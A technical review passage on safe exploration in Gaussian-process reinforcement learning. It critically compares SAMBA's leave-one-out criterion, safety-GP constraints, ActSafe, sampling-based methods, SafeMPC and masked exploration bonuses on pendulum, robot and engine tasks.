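In the example, $\nu = 1$ is one of the values that give the minimum, which is $1 + 5\times 0.4 = 3$. When $\alpha$ is zero, CVaR is the average cost, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1, it approaches the worst possible cost. The list of settings for SAMBA gives $\alpha$ only as a range from 0.5 to 1.

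During training, SAMBA turns the constraint into a penalty by adding a multiple of $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)-\xi$ to the objective and adjusting the multiplier. Because the problem isn't convex, this doesn't guarantee that the final policy stays within the limit $\xi$. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found that $\xi$ was the most important setting for learning a safe policy. They searched at random between 0.01 and 0.05 and found values that worked on every task.

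The safety cost starts well outside the unsafe region. On the pendulum, the cost begins 45 degrees outside the forbidden band on each side, at −25 and 75 degrees, and rises steadily to its maximum at 25 degrees. A policy therefore pays for coming near the band as well as for entering it. (In the usual version of the task, the pendulum has to balance upright at 0 degrees. If that is the target here too, even a perfectly balanced pendulum incurs some safety cost.)

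The designer writes this cost function in advance, and SAMBA evaluates it on simulated rollouts. The learner therefore has the location of the danger from the start and only has to learn how the system moves, which is easier than exploring with no such information.

The constraint applies to simulated rollouts, so how well it protects the real system depends on how accurately the GP predicts that system. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues checked some predictions by eye. They replayed the actions from a real rollout in GPs trained on 20, 40 and 100 samples, and found many similarities to the real dynamics over 100 steps. The constraint can't protect the system while the learner collects its first real samples, because the learner doesn't have a model yet. On the robot-arm task, it collects 1,000 samples this way, a fifth of the total.

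The CVaR limit also has to keep most of the data safe, because the leave-one-out criterion assumes that most of it is. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues concede that this assumption is generally false for a learner that only minimises task cost.

On the pendulum, the condition that most of the data be safe is easy to meet. The unsafe band covers 10 of 360 degrees, so angles spread evenly round the circle would give 35 safe readings for each unsafe one. The score in the band depends more on whether the unsafe readings have close neighbours than on how many safe readings there are elsewhere, as the example with a single unsafe reading showed.

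### The maps of the state space

For the main set of maps, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained GPs on 20, 40 and 100 samples from random rollouts of the pendulum. They computed the entropy and the leave-one-out score at 20,000 test samples from other random rollouts. The colors on each map range from blue for low scores to yellow for high ones, and a red box surrounds the forbidden band.

Entropy was high in the forbidden band and rose further as the training data grew. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues describe leave-one-out as much more conservative, with scores that would guide the policy away from the band. They report similar results for the robot arm.

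Entropy probably rose only relative to the rest of the map, like the widening gap on the clamped pendulum. Refitting the kernel settings to each data set could also have raised the variance in the band.

Another set of maps shows the bootstrap criterion for the pendulum and for a double pendulum on a cart, with each GP trained on 100 samples. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues prefer leave-one-out to bootstrap but give no numbers to support that preference.

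The maps are weak evidence, partly because the comparison is only visual. Each map has 20,000 scores, so it would have been easy to report the average score inside and outside the band, or the share of the highest scores that fell inside it. A pendulum GP has three inputs (angle, angular velocity and torque), so a two-dimensional map leaves out information even for the simplest system. For the larger systems, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues acknowledge that a visual analysis can only give indications.

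The training data also differ from what SAMBA would collect, because the samples came from random actions with no CVaR limit to keep them out of the forbidden band. Each map scores single inputs, so a low score in the band is reassuring only if the inputs on the way there and back also score low.

The number of training samples inside the band is also unclear. If the angles were spread evenly round the circle, a set of 20 samples would have a 57 per cent chance of missing the band, and a set of 100 would have about three samples in it. But random torques don't produce an even spread, and consecutive samples tend to lie close together. Under the leave-one-out formula, the score should be low whether the band has no readings or several close ones, so the maps don't rule out a high score after one isolated visit.

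### Training with and without the exploration term

The training results are more informative because they include numbers. Besides the pendulum and the double pendulum, the tasks were:

- Safe Fetch Reach, in which a robot arm moves its gripper to a point in space, with an unsafe region halfway along
- Safety Gym Car and Safety Gym Point, in which a simulated robot travels from one corner of a square to the opposite one, with a circular hazard in the middle

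Safety Gym is a set of test environments from OpenAI. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues removed its other obstacles and some sensor readings to make the tasks easier for a GP.

In these three tasks, the straight route to the goal passes through the hazard. The learner can't do well by staying near the start, but a short detour avoids the hazard.

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues trained SAMBA with and without the leave-one-out term, keeping the CVaR constraint in both versions. They also trained PPILCO, their adaptation of PILCO, which has neither the term nor the constraint. The next table gives the total safety cost in the real system during training.

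| Task | Neither | Constraint only | Constraint and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Pendulum | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Double pendulum | 97 | 62 | 52 |
| Safe Fetch Reach | 490 | 380 | 210 |
| Safety Gym Car | 470 | 130 | 10 |
| Safety Gym Point | 310 | 560 | 40 |

Adding leave-one-out reduced the safety cost on every task, by about 45 per cent on Safe Fetch Reach and more than 90 per cent on both Safety Gym tasks. On Safety Gym Point, the constraint alone did worse than no constraint, although it used fewer than a tenth as many samples.

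Some of the reduction in safety cost comes from shorter training. SAMBA needed fewer real samples with the leave-one-out term on every task except Safe Fetch Reach, where both versions used 5,000. On the double pendulum, it needed 5,000 samples instead of 6,000, while the safety cost per sample stayed at about 0.010. The cost per sample fell on the other tasks, from 0.076 to 0.042 on Safe Fetch Reach, from 0.16 to 0.017 on the car and from 0.80 to 0.08 on the point robot. It also roughly halved on the single pendulum, but the published costs are too heavily rounded to give a more precise figure.

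After training, each policy ran for 10,000 time steps per random seed. The table below gives the average number of steps spent inside the unsafe region.

| Task | Neither | Constraint only | Constraint and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Pendulum | 2,800 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Double pendulum | 7,100 | 1,200 | 850 |
| Safe Fetch Reach | 1,900 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Safety Gym Car | 7,400 | 1,400 | 1,300 |
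| Safety Gym Point | 5,400 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

The constraint accounts for most of the improvement on every task. On the car task, it prevented 6,000 violations, and the leave-one-out term prevented another 100.

Even with both, the pendulum spent about 15 per cent of its steps in the forbidden band. The lowest figure, for the double pendulum, was 8.5 per cent. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues point out that a CVaR limit doesn't prohibit violations and that none of the other methods reached zero either. Still, these rates would be unacceptable on a machine where each violation could break something.

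All these figures are averages over five random seeds, with no measure of spread. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues tested for statistical significance only on the two Safety Gym tasks. A change from 1,400 to 1,300 violations could easily be due to chance, but a drop in training cost from 560 to 40 is much less likely to be.

### Meeting the limit

The best evidence for the leave-one-out term is from Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, who checked on four tasks whether finished policies stayed within a CVaR limit.

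| Task | Limit | Median safety cost without leave-one-out | Median safety cost with leave-one-out | Within the limit without leave-one-out? | Within the limit with leave-one-out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| Safe Fetch Reach | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| Safety Gym Car | 5 | 3.4 | 2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Safety Gym Point | 10 | 2.2 | 0.62 | No | Yes |

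Adding the leave-one-out term turned failure into success on three of the four tasks. On Safety Gym Point, the median cost was far below the limit in both versions, so the version without the term must have failed because of a few rollouts with very high costs. That version met the limit on average, so a limit on the average cost would not have revealed this failure.

The extra safety came with lower returns on all four tasks. On Safe Fetch Reach, the average return fell from −0.57 to −2.27, the lowest of the ten methods with results. On the other three tasks, returns fell by only about 3 to 16 per cent. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report a clear trade-off between returns and safety, though all the policies still reached their targets. On the robot arm, the exploration term may have made the policy safer partly by making it more conservative.

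### How much of the gain comes from the criterion?

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report that SAMBA reduces samples and violations by orders of magnitude compared with the best existing methods. Their figures support this for samples. On the pendulum, SAMBA used 1,600 samples, while SPPO, a model-free method that limits the average safety cost, used a million. The safety cost of training was 10 for SAMBA and 67,000 for SPPO.

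Very little of that difference comes from the acquisition function. PPILCO has no safety constraint or exploration term, yet it needed only 2,000 samples and had a training cost of 40. The difference comes mainly from the GP, which moved the dangerous practice into simulation, as Cowen-Rivers and colleagues say. The gap in violations after training is also much smaller than the summary suggests, with 1,700 for SPPO's pendulum policy and 1,500 for SAMBA's.

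Cowen-Rivers and colleagues also tried the leave-one-out term without the CVaR constraint, but left out the figures because the results were very similar to PPILCO's. This is arguably the most important result for choosing an acquisition function, since it suggests that leave-one-out did little for safety by itself. It fits the argument that the criterion favours places near the data, whether or not they are safe.

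The published runs don't test the full algorithm with entropy or the bootstrap criterion in place of leave-one-out. They show that leave-one-out is better than no exploration term when a CVaR constraint is present, but not that it is better than entropy under the same constraint. Only a direct test could show whether the constraint would keep an entropy-seeking policy out of the unsafe region, which might make the choice of criterion unimportant for safety, or whether the entropy term would overwhelm the constraint.

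A fair test would also include a version of the entropy criterion that gives no reward inside the hazard, since SAMBA's safety cost already requires the designer to know where the hazard is.

The leave-one-out runs are also difficult to interpret. SAMBA uses one policy both to collect data and to do the task afterwards, so the exploration term is still part of the objective when training ends. Leave-one-out could therefore have helped by leading the learner to more useful data, or by keeping the policy close to familiar states, where the GP predicts well and a policy trained in simulation is more likely to behave as planned.

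If the second explanation is right, the criterion improves safety by discouraging visits to unfamiliar states rather than by selecting informative measurements. One test would be to collect data with the leave-one-out term and then train a fresh policy on the same data without that term. If the fresh policy lost the gains in safety, the data alone could not explain them. Another test would be to replace the exploration term with a penalty on posterior variance, which also discourages unfamiliar states but is not designed to measure information. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues report neither test.

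They acknowledge that staying near safe data can make sampling too cautious and hinder learning of the task. For example, a humanoid robot that has to learn to stand, then walk, and eventually run may need to explore boldly, beyond anything in its data. They leave this problem to future work. The five tasks barely test whether the criterion is too cautious, because the task cost has most of the weight and pulls the learner towards a goal it can reach by a short route.

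### Differences between the 2020 and 2022 versions

The work first appeared as a preprint in 2020. The 2022 journal version added the two Safety Gym tasks, another method for comparison, the remark about runs without the CVaR constraint, and the warning about excessive caution. It also increased the random seeds from three to five.

The journal version discusses the maps more cautiously than the preprint. The preprint says it is clear that both leave-one-out and bootstrap encourage exploration of safe regions. The journal version says the results suggest this for leave-one-out, and its discussion of the maps draws no conclusion about bootstrap. The number of training samples used for the double-pendulum map also fell from 500 to 100.

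The weighting of the exploration term changed too. The preprint recalculates the weight at every policy update, choosing the one that makes the combined gradient of the two objectives as short as possible. This is a standard way to find a change that improves both objectives whenever one exists. In the journal version, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues say they tried this rule but kept a constant weight because it performed well.

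Despite these changes, the violations after training are identical to the reported precision in the two versions, for all ten methods and all three original tasks. Averages over five seeds would normally differ from averages over three, so it is unclear which settings produced the published figures.

The journal version also appears to contain a copying error. CPO, STRPO and SPPO are model-free methods that limit the average safety cost. Each has the same violations and safety costs after training on Safety Gym Car as on Safe Pendulum, and the same on Safety Gym Point as on the double pendulum. Twelve matching figures on unrelated tasks are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the comparison with these methods on Safety Gym is unreliable. The figures for SAMBA with and without leave-one-out don't repeat in this way.

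Anyone trying to reproduce the results would also find smaller discrepancies. For example, the text of the journal version gives a maximum rollout length of 100 steps, but its list of settings gives 30. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues were still working on releasing their code when that version came out.

### Later work

There seems to be no independent replication of SAMBA, and no later experiment that compares all three criteria. Cowen-Rivers (2023) presents the work again in a doctoral thesis, *Pushing The Limits of Sample-Efficient Optimisation*, with the same five kinds of task. Cowen-Rivers concludes that an acquisition function helps to guide exploration and reduces the number of samples needed for a safe policy, but was also first author on the original study, so the thesis isn't independent confirmation.

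Other researchers have mostly kept to criteria that seek uncertainty. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer used entropy as their only baseline because they consider it the state of the art in machine learning for active learning, including safe active learning. They explain why they ruled out several alternatives, including two of their own criteria that did poorly in preliminary tests, but those alternatives do not include leave-one-out or bootstrap. *ActSafe* introduces a reinforcement learning method that also seeks uncertainty about the dynamics, while making pessimistic assumptions about whether a plan will satisfy the safety constraints.

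## Can uncertainty-seeking exploration be made safe by adding a constraint?

Researchers who keep an uncertainty-seeking score usually deal with danger by shortening the list of candidates. The learner still measures where its model is least certain, but it may choose only from the safe set, which contains the inputs that the model considers safe with at least a chosen probability. Let $z(x)$ be a quantity that is negative only where the input $x$ is unsafe. The next measurement then solves

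$$\max_x\; H(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(z(x)\ge 0\mid \text{data}\big) > 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk of an unsafe measurement that the designer will accept. (It is not the $\alpha$ in CVaR.)

The learner doesn't know $z$ in advance. It therefore records a safety signal with every measurement and fits a second GP to that signal.

Suppose a sensor on the clamped pendulum gives a positive reading at safe angles and a negative one in the forbidden band. At 15 degrees it reads 1. The safety GP has the same signal variance, length-scale and noise variance as the torque GP, but its prior mean is −2. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, chose this prior mean so that regions without data would count as unsafe. (Their paper first appeared in 2018, and the 2024 version corrects some of its results.)

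| Angle | Posterior variance, both GPs | Mean of the safety signal | Probability of being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.010 | 0.97 | over 99.9% |
| 17° | 0.156 | 0.74 | 97% |
| 18° | 0.309 | 0.48 | 81% |
| 20° | 0.636 | −0.20 | 40% |
| 25° | 0.982 | −1.60 | 5% |

Entropy alone ranks 25 degrees highest of the five. If the designer requires a 95 per cent probability of safety, the safe set runs from about 12.8 to 17.2 degrees. Entropy within that set is still highest at the edges, so the learner measures at one end of it.

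The prior mean matters most where there are no data. With a prior mean of −2 and a variance of 1, an unvisited angle has a 2 per cent probability of being safe. With a prior mean of 0 the probability would be 50 per cent, and a designer who required only a 40 per cent probability of safety would have allowed every angle on the machine. As with the leave-one-out and bootstrap criteria, the caution comes from the GP's predictions far from the data.

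### Checking whole trajectories

Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues presented an early version of this method in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015). They had combustion engines and gas turbines in mind, where a bad measurement can do damage and the measurement budget is limited. The method uses a GP classifier to sort inputs into safe and unsafe, and differential entropy to choose the next input to measure. They derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on a policy-exploration task in which an inverted pendulum must stay upright.

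Schreiter and colleagues designed their method for separate measurements, and Zimmer and colleagues extended it to systems that the learner has to keep moving. Their GP takes the current control setting and a few earlier ones as input, because the output depends on both. The learner plans one short ramp at a time. Each ramp starts where the last one ended, so the learner only has to choose its end point.

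A ramp contains $m$ measurements, and all of them have to be safe together:

$$P(z_1\ge 0,\dots,z_m\ge 0\mid\text{data}) > 1-\alpha.$$

This is stricter than checking the points one by one. If each of five points is safe with probability 0.99, the probability that all five are safe could be as low as 0.95.

The score also covers the whole ramp. It is the determinant of the predicted covariance matrix of the $m$ outputs, which ranks ramps by joint entropy. Unlike a sum of variances, the determinant does not count the same uncertainty twice. A ramp that measured the same uncertain input twice would have a determinant of zero, however large the two variances were.

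The main application was a high-pressure injection system of the kind that delivers fuel to an engine. The controls are an actuation signal and the engine speed, and a bad combination of the two can push the pressure high enough to damage the system. The safety signal is

$$z = 1-\exp\left(\frac{\psi-\psi_{\max}}{\lambda_p}\right),$$

where $\psi$ is the measured pressure, $\psi_{\max}$ is the limit of 18 megapascals, and $\lambda_p$ sets how quickly the signal falls near the limit. If $\lambda_p$ were 2 megapascals, the signal would be 0.98 at a pressure of 10, 0.39 at 17 and −0.65 at 19. It hardly changes at harmless pressures and drops steeply close to the limit.

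An expert chose a safe operating point, and the learner began with 25 trajectories around it. It then planned 250 ramps of five points each, in a space with seven inputs. If the pressure went over the limit, the system interrupted the run and the ramp counted as unsafe.

For comparison, Zimmer and colleagues drew ramps at random and used the first that met the same safety constraint. They report that choosing ramps by uncertainty reduced the prediction error faster and mapped the safe region sooner, here and on a simulated system with four inputs. When they removed the constraint in a simulation, more than 40 per cent of the ramps were unsafe on average. Without a constraint, a competing criterion based on how strongly the predictions respond to the controls was no safer.

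### What the probability guarantee covers

To limit the risk of any unsafe ramp among $N$ to $\delta$, the designer sets $\alpha=\delta/N$. This works because the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, $N\alpha=\delta$. For 250 ramps and a total risk of 5 per cent, each ramp needs at least a 99.98 per cent probability of being safe.

The experiments used far looser settings. The corrected caption for the pressure comparison gives $\alpha$ as both 0.5 and 0.8. Even at 0.5, the sum is 125, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the risk. Zimmer and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a way to trade speed against safety, because requiring complete safety would keep the learner in its initial area. The theorem also assumes that the safety GP's uncertainty estimates are correct.

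They also prove a result about learning: the average determinant along the chosen ramps shrinks at least as fast as $(\log n)^{d+1}/n$, where $n$ is the number of ramps and $d$ the number of inputs. The original version covered any other sequence of trajectories, but the corrected version covers only those that start where the learner's own ramps start. The bound is also of little help for an experiment as short as theirs, because with seven inputs the expression rises until $n$ is about 3,000 before falling.

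Checking the constraint takes a lot of computation. No simple formula gives the joint probability that every point along a ramp is safe, so Zimmer and colleagues estimate it by drawing random samples from the safety GP. If the required probability is 99.98 per cent, a ramp that only just passes would produce on average two unsafe draws in 10,000, so the learner would need many thousands of draws for every candidate.

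Tebbe and colleagues reduce the number of draws by estimating the median of the highest value that the safety-critical quantity reaches along a trajectory. A standard inequality for GPs then bounds the probability that this peak exceeds its median by a given amount. For example, suppose the median peak pressure is 15 megapascals, the largest standard deviation anywhere on the path is 0.6, and the limit is 18. The limit is five standard deviations above the median, so the probability of exceeding it is at most about 3 in 10 million. Estimating the median takes far fewer samples than estimating such a small probability directly. They report faster evaluation with no loss of accuracy or exploration speed, and validated the method on a real engine example.

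Refitting two GPs and searching for the best safe candidate after every measurement can also be too slow for real-time decisions. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Decision-Making*, therefore train a neural network beforehand on simulated functions, so that it can propose measurements without refitting the GPs or repeating the search.

### Optimism about the dynamics, pessimism about safety

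A safety GP suits problems where the dangerous regions are unknown. In many control problems, as in SAMBA, the designer knows which states are dangerous but not which actions lead to them. *ActSafe* addresses this kind of problem. It assumes a known cost $c$ for each state and action and learns only the dynamics.

After each episode, the learner works out which dynamics are still plausible. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every function $f$ that stays within $\beta$ posterior standard deviations of the GP's mean at every input. The next policy solves

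$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t\|\sigma(x_t,u_t)\|\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le d.$$

The objective adds up the model's uncertainty along the trajectory, under the plausible dynamics that lead through the most uncertain states. The constraint requires the policy's expected cost to stay within the limit $d$ even under the plausible dynamics that make that cost highest.

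Suppose the mean prediction for a planned swing is a peak of 16 degrees, but predictions from the plausible models range from 12 to 21 degrees. The forbidden band begins at 20, so with a limit of zero the learner has to reject the swing. If gentler swings narrow the range to 15–18 degrees, the planned swing becomes acceptable.

The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the learner runs meets the cost limit on the true system. It needs four assumptions:

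- the learner starts with at least one policy that meets the limit
- the dynamics and the cost can't change faster than some fixed rate from one input to the next, and all policies are continuous
- random disturbances are independent and normally distributed, with constant variance
- the dynamics have a bounded norm in the function space that belongs to the kernel, which roughly means that they are no larger or more irregular than the kernel allows for

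The limit applies to the *expected* total cost of an episode, so it restricts rare, severe failures less than SAMBA's CVaR constraint does. However, SAMBA has no guarantee of this kind during learning.

The theorem also shows that, after enough episodes, the learner can find a policy within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best one it can reach safely. The required number of episodes increases with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and with the sixth power of the episode length. Doubling the length multiplies the latter factor by 64, so the theorem doesn't give a practical forecast of how long learning will take.

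In simulation, *ActSafe* explored a pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes each with GP models and incurred no safety cost. A version that planned with only the mean prediction did incur costs, as did the unconstrained explorer by Sukhija and colleagues. On the pendulum, both the constrained and the unconstrained learner covered the state space well, but only the constrained one stayed inside the safety boundary. It then scored lower on the swing-up task that followed, because its planner remained pessimistic.

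These runs used a heuristic approximation, because finding the worst plausible dynamics exactly is intractable in continuous spaces. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which shares two authors with *ActSafe*, acknowledges that such heuristics give up the original guarantee.

For tasks controlled from camera images, neural networks replace the GP, and the learner no longer starts with a trustworthy model, so it gets a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which unsafe behaviour carries no penalty. After that, it violated the constraints much less than three competing methods on three tasks, with ten random seeds each, although one competitor, LAMBDA, earned slightly higher returns. The warm-up accounts for less than 5 per cent of the data, but on a real robot it would need a padded room or close supervision.

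The choice of score still matters once the constraint is in place. In three tasks where the learner got a reward only for reaching the goal, a version that simply pursued the reward did much worse than the uncertainty-seeking version. The uncertainty-seeking version exceeded the cost limit once, on one task. In another task with rare rewards, balancing a pole on a cart, random exploration wasn't enough to learn a good model, even though it ignored safety at first.

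### Requiring safety under every sampled model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws $M$ complete dynamics functions from the GP prior before learning starts and requires a policy to meet the cost limit under all of them, rather than searching for the worst plausible dynamics. After each episode, the learner clips every sample to the GP's current confidence band. As the band narrows, extreme samples move towards the mean, and policies they had ruled out become available.

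The safety argument requires at least one sample that is close to the true dynamics. If a policy is safe under all the samples, it is then safe under that one, and a small extra margin covers the remaining difference. To have a sample within $\zeta$ of the truth everywhere with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

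samples. Here $d_x$ is the number of state coordinates, $B$ is the bound on the norm of the dynamics, and $\phi(\zeta)$ increases as the required match gets closer.

This number can be enormous. Take two state coordinates, $\delta=0.05$ and $\phi(\zeta)=3$. With $B=1$ the formula asks for about 3,300 samples, but with $B=3$ it asks for nearly 10 million. The extra safety margin makes a close match necessary, because it equals

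$$\Delta_\zeta=\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the disturbances. With two coordinates, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 and a disturbance of 0.1, a margin of 1 requires a sample that matches the true dynamics to within 0.000007. The paper describes the bound as a conservative worst case and reports that far fewer samples are enough in practice. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to runs with fewer samples, although it explains why the method works.

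The method also encourages exploration through a constraint rather than a bonus for uncertainty. The learner maximizes the task reward, subject to the cost limit and the requirement that total uncertainty along the predicted trajectory exceed a threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy already exceeds the threshold, this requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy does, the learner stops exploring, because nothing it can safely do would teach it much.

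A threshold can be easier to set than a bonus. For example, suppose three safe plans have the following predicted returns and uncertainties.

| Plan | Return | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 20 |

With a threshold of 2, the learner picks B, giving up little return while still learning something. If it instead maximises the return plus a weight times the uncertainty, it picks A at a weight of 0.49, B at 0.51, and C at 0.54, where it abandons the task. A designer who wanted B would have to choose a weight from a very narrow range.

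With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the learner uses meets the limit on expected cost, and the learner stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach from the starting policy by gradual safe changes. The assumptions resemble those of *ActSafe*, but the starting requirement is stricter in one respect. The designer has to supply a prior model and a known bound on its error, and at least one policy must be safe, with some margin, under *every* dynamics function within that bound.

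On the simulated pendulum and cart-pole, the method stayed within its cost limit throughout, with five random seeds. Enforcing the constraint only on the mean prediction led to violations on both tasks. On the pendulum, the full method also reached a good policy faster than two versions of *ActSafe* that explored for three or five episodes before turning to the task. This is reasonable, since exploring first delays work on the task. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the new method's developers ran it.

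They also drove a remote-controlled race car round an obstacle made of tyres, with 60 control decisions a second. They replaced the GP with an ensemble of neural networks and built the starting model from a data set of real trajectories. In three repetitions, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the safety limit, while a version that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher collision costs. The GP theorem doesn't cover this set-up, but the experiment is useful evidence from hardware.

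### Always keeping a way back

A limit on expected cost may still allow occasional violations. Some controllers are designed to prevent violations at every step, and Jagdt and colleagues combine one of these, SafeMPC, with an uncertainty-seeking score. SafeMPC uses model predictive control, which means it plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

The learner starts with an approximate physical model and uses a GP to learn the model's error. It uses the GP's confidence bounds to compute, for each planned step, a set that should contain the true state. Every set must lie within the permitted states, and the last must also be inside a safe region where a backup controller can keep the system indefinitely. Of the plans that meet these conditions, the learner picks the one with the largest sum of posterior standard deviations.

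If the system is safe now, it already has a plan that ends in the safe region, so it can follow that plan even if it later finds no better one. This gives the strongest guarantee of the methods described here. With two state coordinates and a 95 per cent confidence level for each, the probability that the system never breaks a limit on its states or actions is at least 90 per cent. But requiring such a plan limits how far the learner can go. In the pendulum simulation, each plan covered four steps of 0.05 seconds, so the pendulum could never be more than 0.2 seconds from its safe region, which extends at most 20 degrees either side of upright.

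The confidence bounds have to hold at all inputs at once. For an ordinary GP they have the form

$$|g(x,u)-\mu(x,u)|\le \beta\,\sigma(x,u),\qquad \beta\ge B,$$

where $g$ is the true error of the physical model. Jagdt and colleagues used $B=20$ for the pendulum, so the band reaches at least 20 posterior standard deviations to each side of the mean. An ordinary 95 per cent interval for a single normal prediction reaches about 2. The wider band protects against an unfavourable function anywhere in the allowed class, but the learner has to treat many harmless plans as dangerous.

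$B$ is also hard to know in practice. In the simulation, it was estimated from noise-free samples of the model's error, which nobody would have for a real machine with unknown dynamics. The physical model was also good from the start. It used a linear approximation of the pendulum's motion near upright and assumed a mass of 0.149 kilograms instead of 0.15.

Their own contribution is mainly speed. Updating a GP gets slower as data accumulate, which is a problem for a controller that has to replan many times a second. They approximate the kernel with a finite sum of sines and cosines at fixed frequencies, so the work depends on the number of these features instead of the number of measurements. This sum can't represent every function exactly, so the confidence bound gets an extra term for the approximation error.

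In the pendulum simulations, the fast model and the full GP explored similar regions, respected the limits and collected about the same amount of information. The fast model's time per decision hardly changed with the size of the initial data set. In the tests where the pendulum moved continuously, both models stayed fixed during each run, so the results measure how informative the planned data were, not how quickly the learner improved.

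### Masking the bonus near danger

A designer without a bound on the dynamics or a backup controller can use a simpler device, which is to shrink the reward for uncertainty wherever danger seems likely. In the method of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, the learner receives

$$(1-\lambda)\,r+\lambda\,c_a\,\sigma^2(x,u)\,\big(1-\hat p\big)^{\kappa}$$

at each step. Here $r$ is the task reward, $\sigma^2$ is the variance among the predictions of an ensemble of neural networks, and $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of a catastrophe. The exponent $\kappa$ sets how strongly the mask works, and $c_a$ scales the exploration bonus. The weight $\lambda$ never exceeds one half, and it falls as the dynamics model becomes more certain.

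Another ensemble, the Blocker, estimates the catastrophe probability. A person watches the learner for a while and labels states as dangerous or not, and the Blocker learns to reproduce these labels. Xu and colleagues argue that people often judge danger by feel, as a driving instructor does before braking, and couldn't write that judgement down as a cost function.

On the clamped pendulum, a good Blocker would shrink the bonus at 25 degrees but not at 5, whereas variance can't distinguish the two angles. The mask has to be strong, however, for the learner to choose a well-known safe angle over an unknown dangerous one. The variance at 15 degrees is only 0.01, so with $\kappa=2$ the bonus at 25 degrees is larger than the bonus at 15 until the predicted probability of a catastrophe at 25 reaches about 90 per cent. With $\kappa=10$, the threshold is about 37 per cent.

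A masked bonus removes one reason to visit dangerous states, but the learner may still go there to earn task reward, or end up there by accident when an action is imprecise. Xu and colleagues therefore add a check before every action. The learner simulates the next few steps in its dynamics model, and if the Blocker predicts too high a risk at any step, a planner takes over and chooses a different action.

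This planner contains a relative of the leave-one-out criterion. It collects the unsafe states in a separate data set and measures how much that set's distribution would change if it also contained the planned state. A small change means that the planned state resembles known dangers, so the planner looks for a large one. SAMBA rewards influence from data that it assumes to be mostly safe, whereas this score rewards distance from data that are definitely unsafe. (The published formula *adds* the predicted probability of a catastrophe to the planner's reward, although the stated purpose requires subtracting it.)

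Xu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with five random seeds each, and reported fewer catastrophes and better sample efficiency than the baselines. The closest baseline, an earlier method called HIRL, used the same Blocker and planner but lacked the masked bonus, the simulated look-ahead and the graded penalty near danger, so the comparison can't show how much the mask contributed. The method has no guarantee, and it depends on the Blocker recognising dangers that nobody has labelled.

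### What the learner has to know beforehand

Each method gets its safety from information that someone supplies before learning begins. The last row describes SAMBA with its leave-one-out term.

| Method | Starting point | Information about danger | Main assumptions | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety GP | Some safe trajectories | A signal that the learner can measure | The safety GP's uncertainty is correct | Limited probability of any unsafe trajectory |
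| Optimism and pessimism | At least one safe policy | A known cost function | Bounded, smooth dynamics | Expected cost within the limit |
| Sampled dynamics | A policy that is safe under every model the prior allows | A known cost function | Bounded dynamics with a known bound | Expected cost within the limit |
| Predictive control | A safe region and a backup controller | Known limits on states and actions | Bounded model error with a known bound | No violations at any step, with a chosen probability |
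| Masked bonus | A period of human oversight | Human labels | The Blocker generalises well | None |
| Leave-one-out with CVaR | None; the first policy is random | A known cost function | Most of the data are safe | None |

The leave-one-out criterion by itself needs even less, because it uses only the readings and requires no safety signal, starting policy or bound on the dynamics. This is its advantage over a constraint, but the advantage is smaller in SAMBA, which relies on the designer's cost function for information about danger.

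A safe starting point is often the hardest requirement to meet. For an engine on a test bench, an expert can usually name a harmless operating point, and the manufacturer has probably published a pressure limit. A balancing robot may have a backup controller from an earlier design. A newly built robot may have neither a known safe operating point nor a backup controller, in which case the guarantees don't apply. The warm-up for camera-based tasks is unpenalised because of the same problem, and in that respect it is no safer than SAMBA's random first policy.

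The published violation counts are not directly comparable. The GP version of *ActSafe* incurred no safety cost on its pendulum task, while SAMBA accumulated a cost of 10 on a different pendulum task. The two tasks define danger differently, and only one of the learners started with a trusted policy.

A designer could also apply the leave-one-out criterion inside a certified safe set. If the constraint is reliable, this would mostly slow the learner down. In the clamped-pendulum example, leave-one-out would select another measurement at 15 degrees and gain 0.34 nats of information about the torque there. Entropy would select the edge of the safe set, at 17.2 degrees, and gain about 1.5 nats about the torque at that angle. Both angles meet the 95 per cent requirement, but 15 degrees has a much larger margin, which would be useful if the designer didn't trust the safety GP's probabilities.

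## Can a cautious criterion ever enlarge the region known to be safe?

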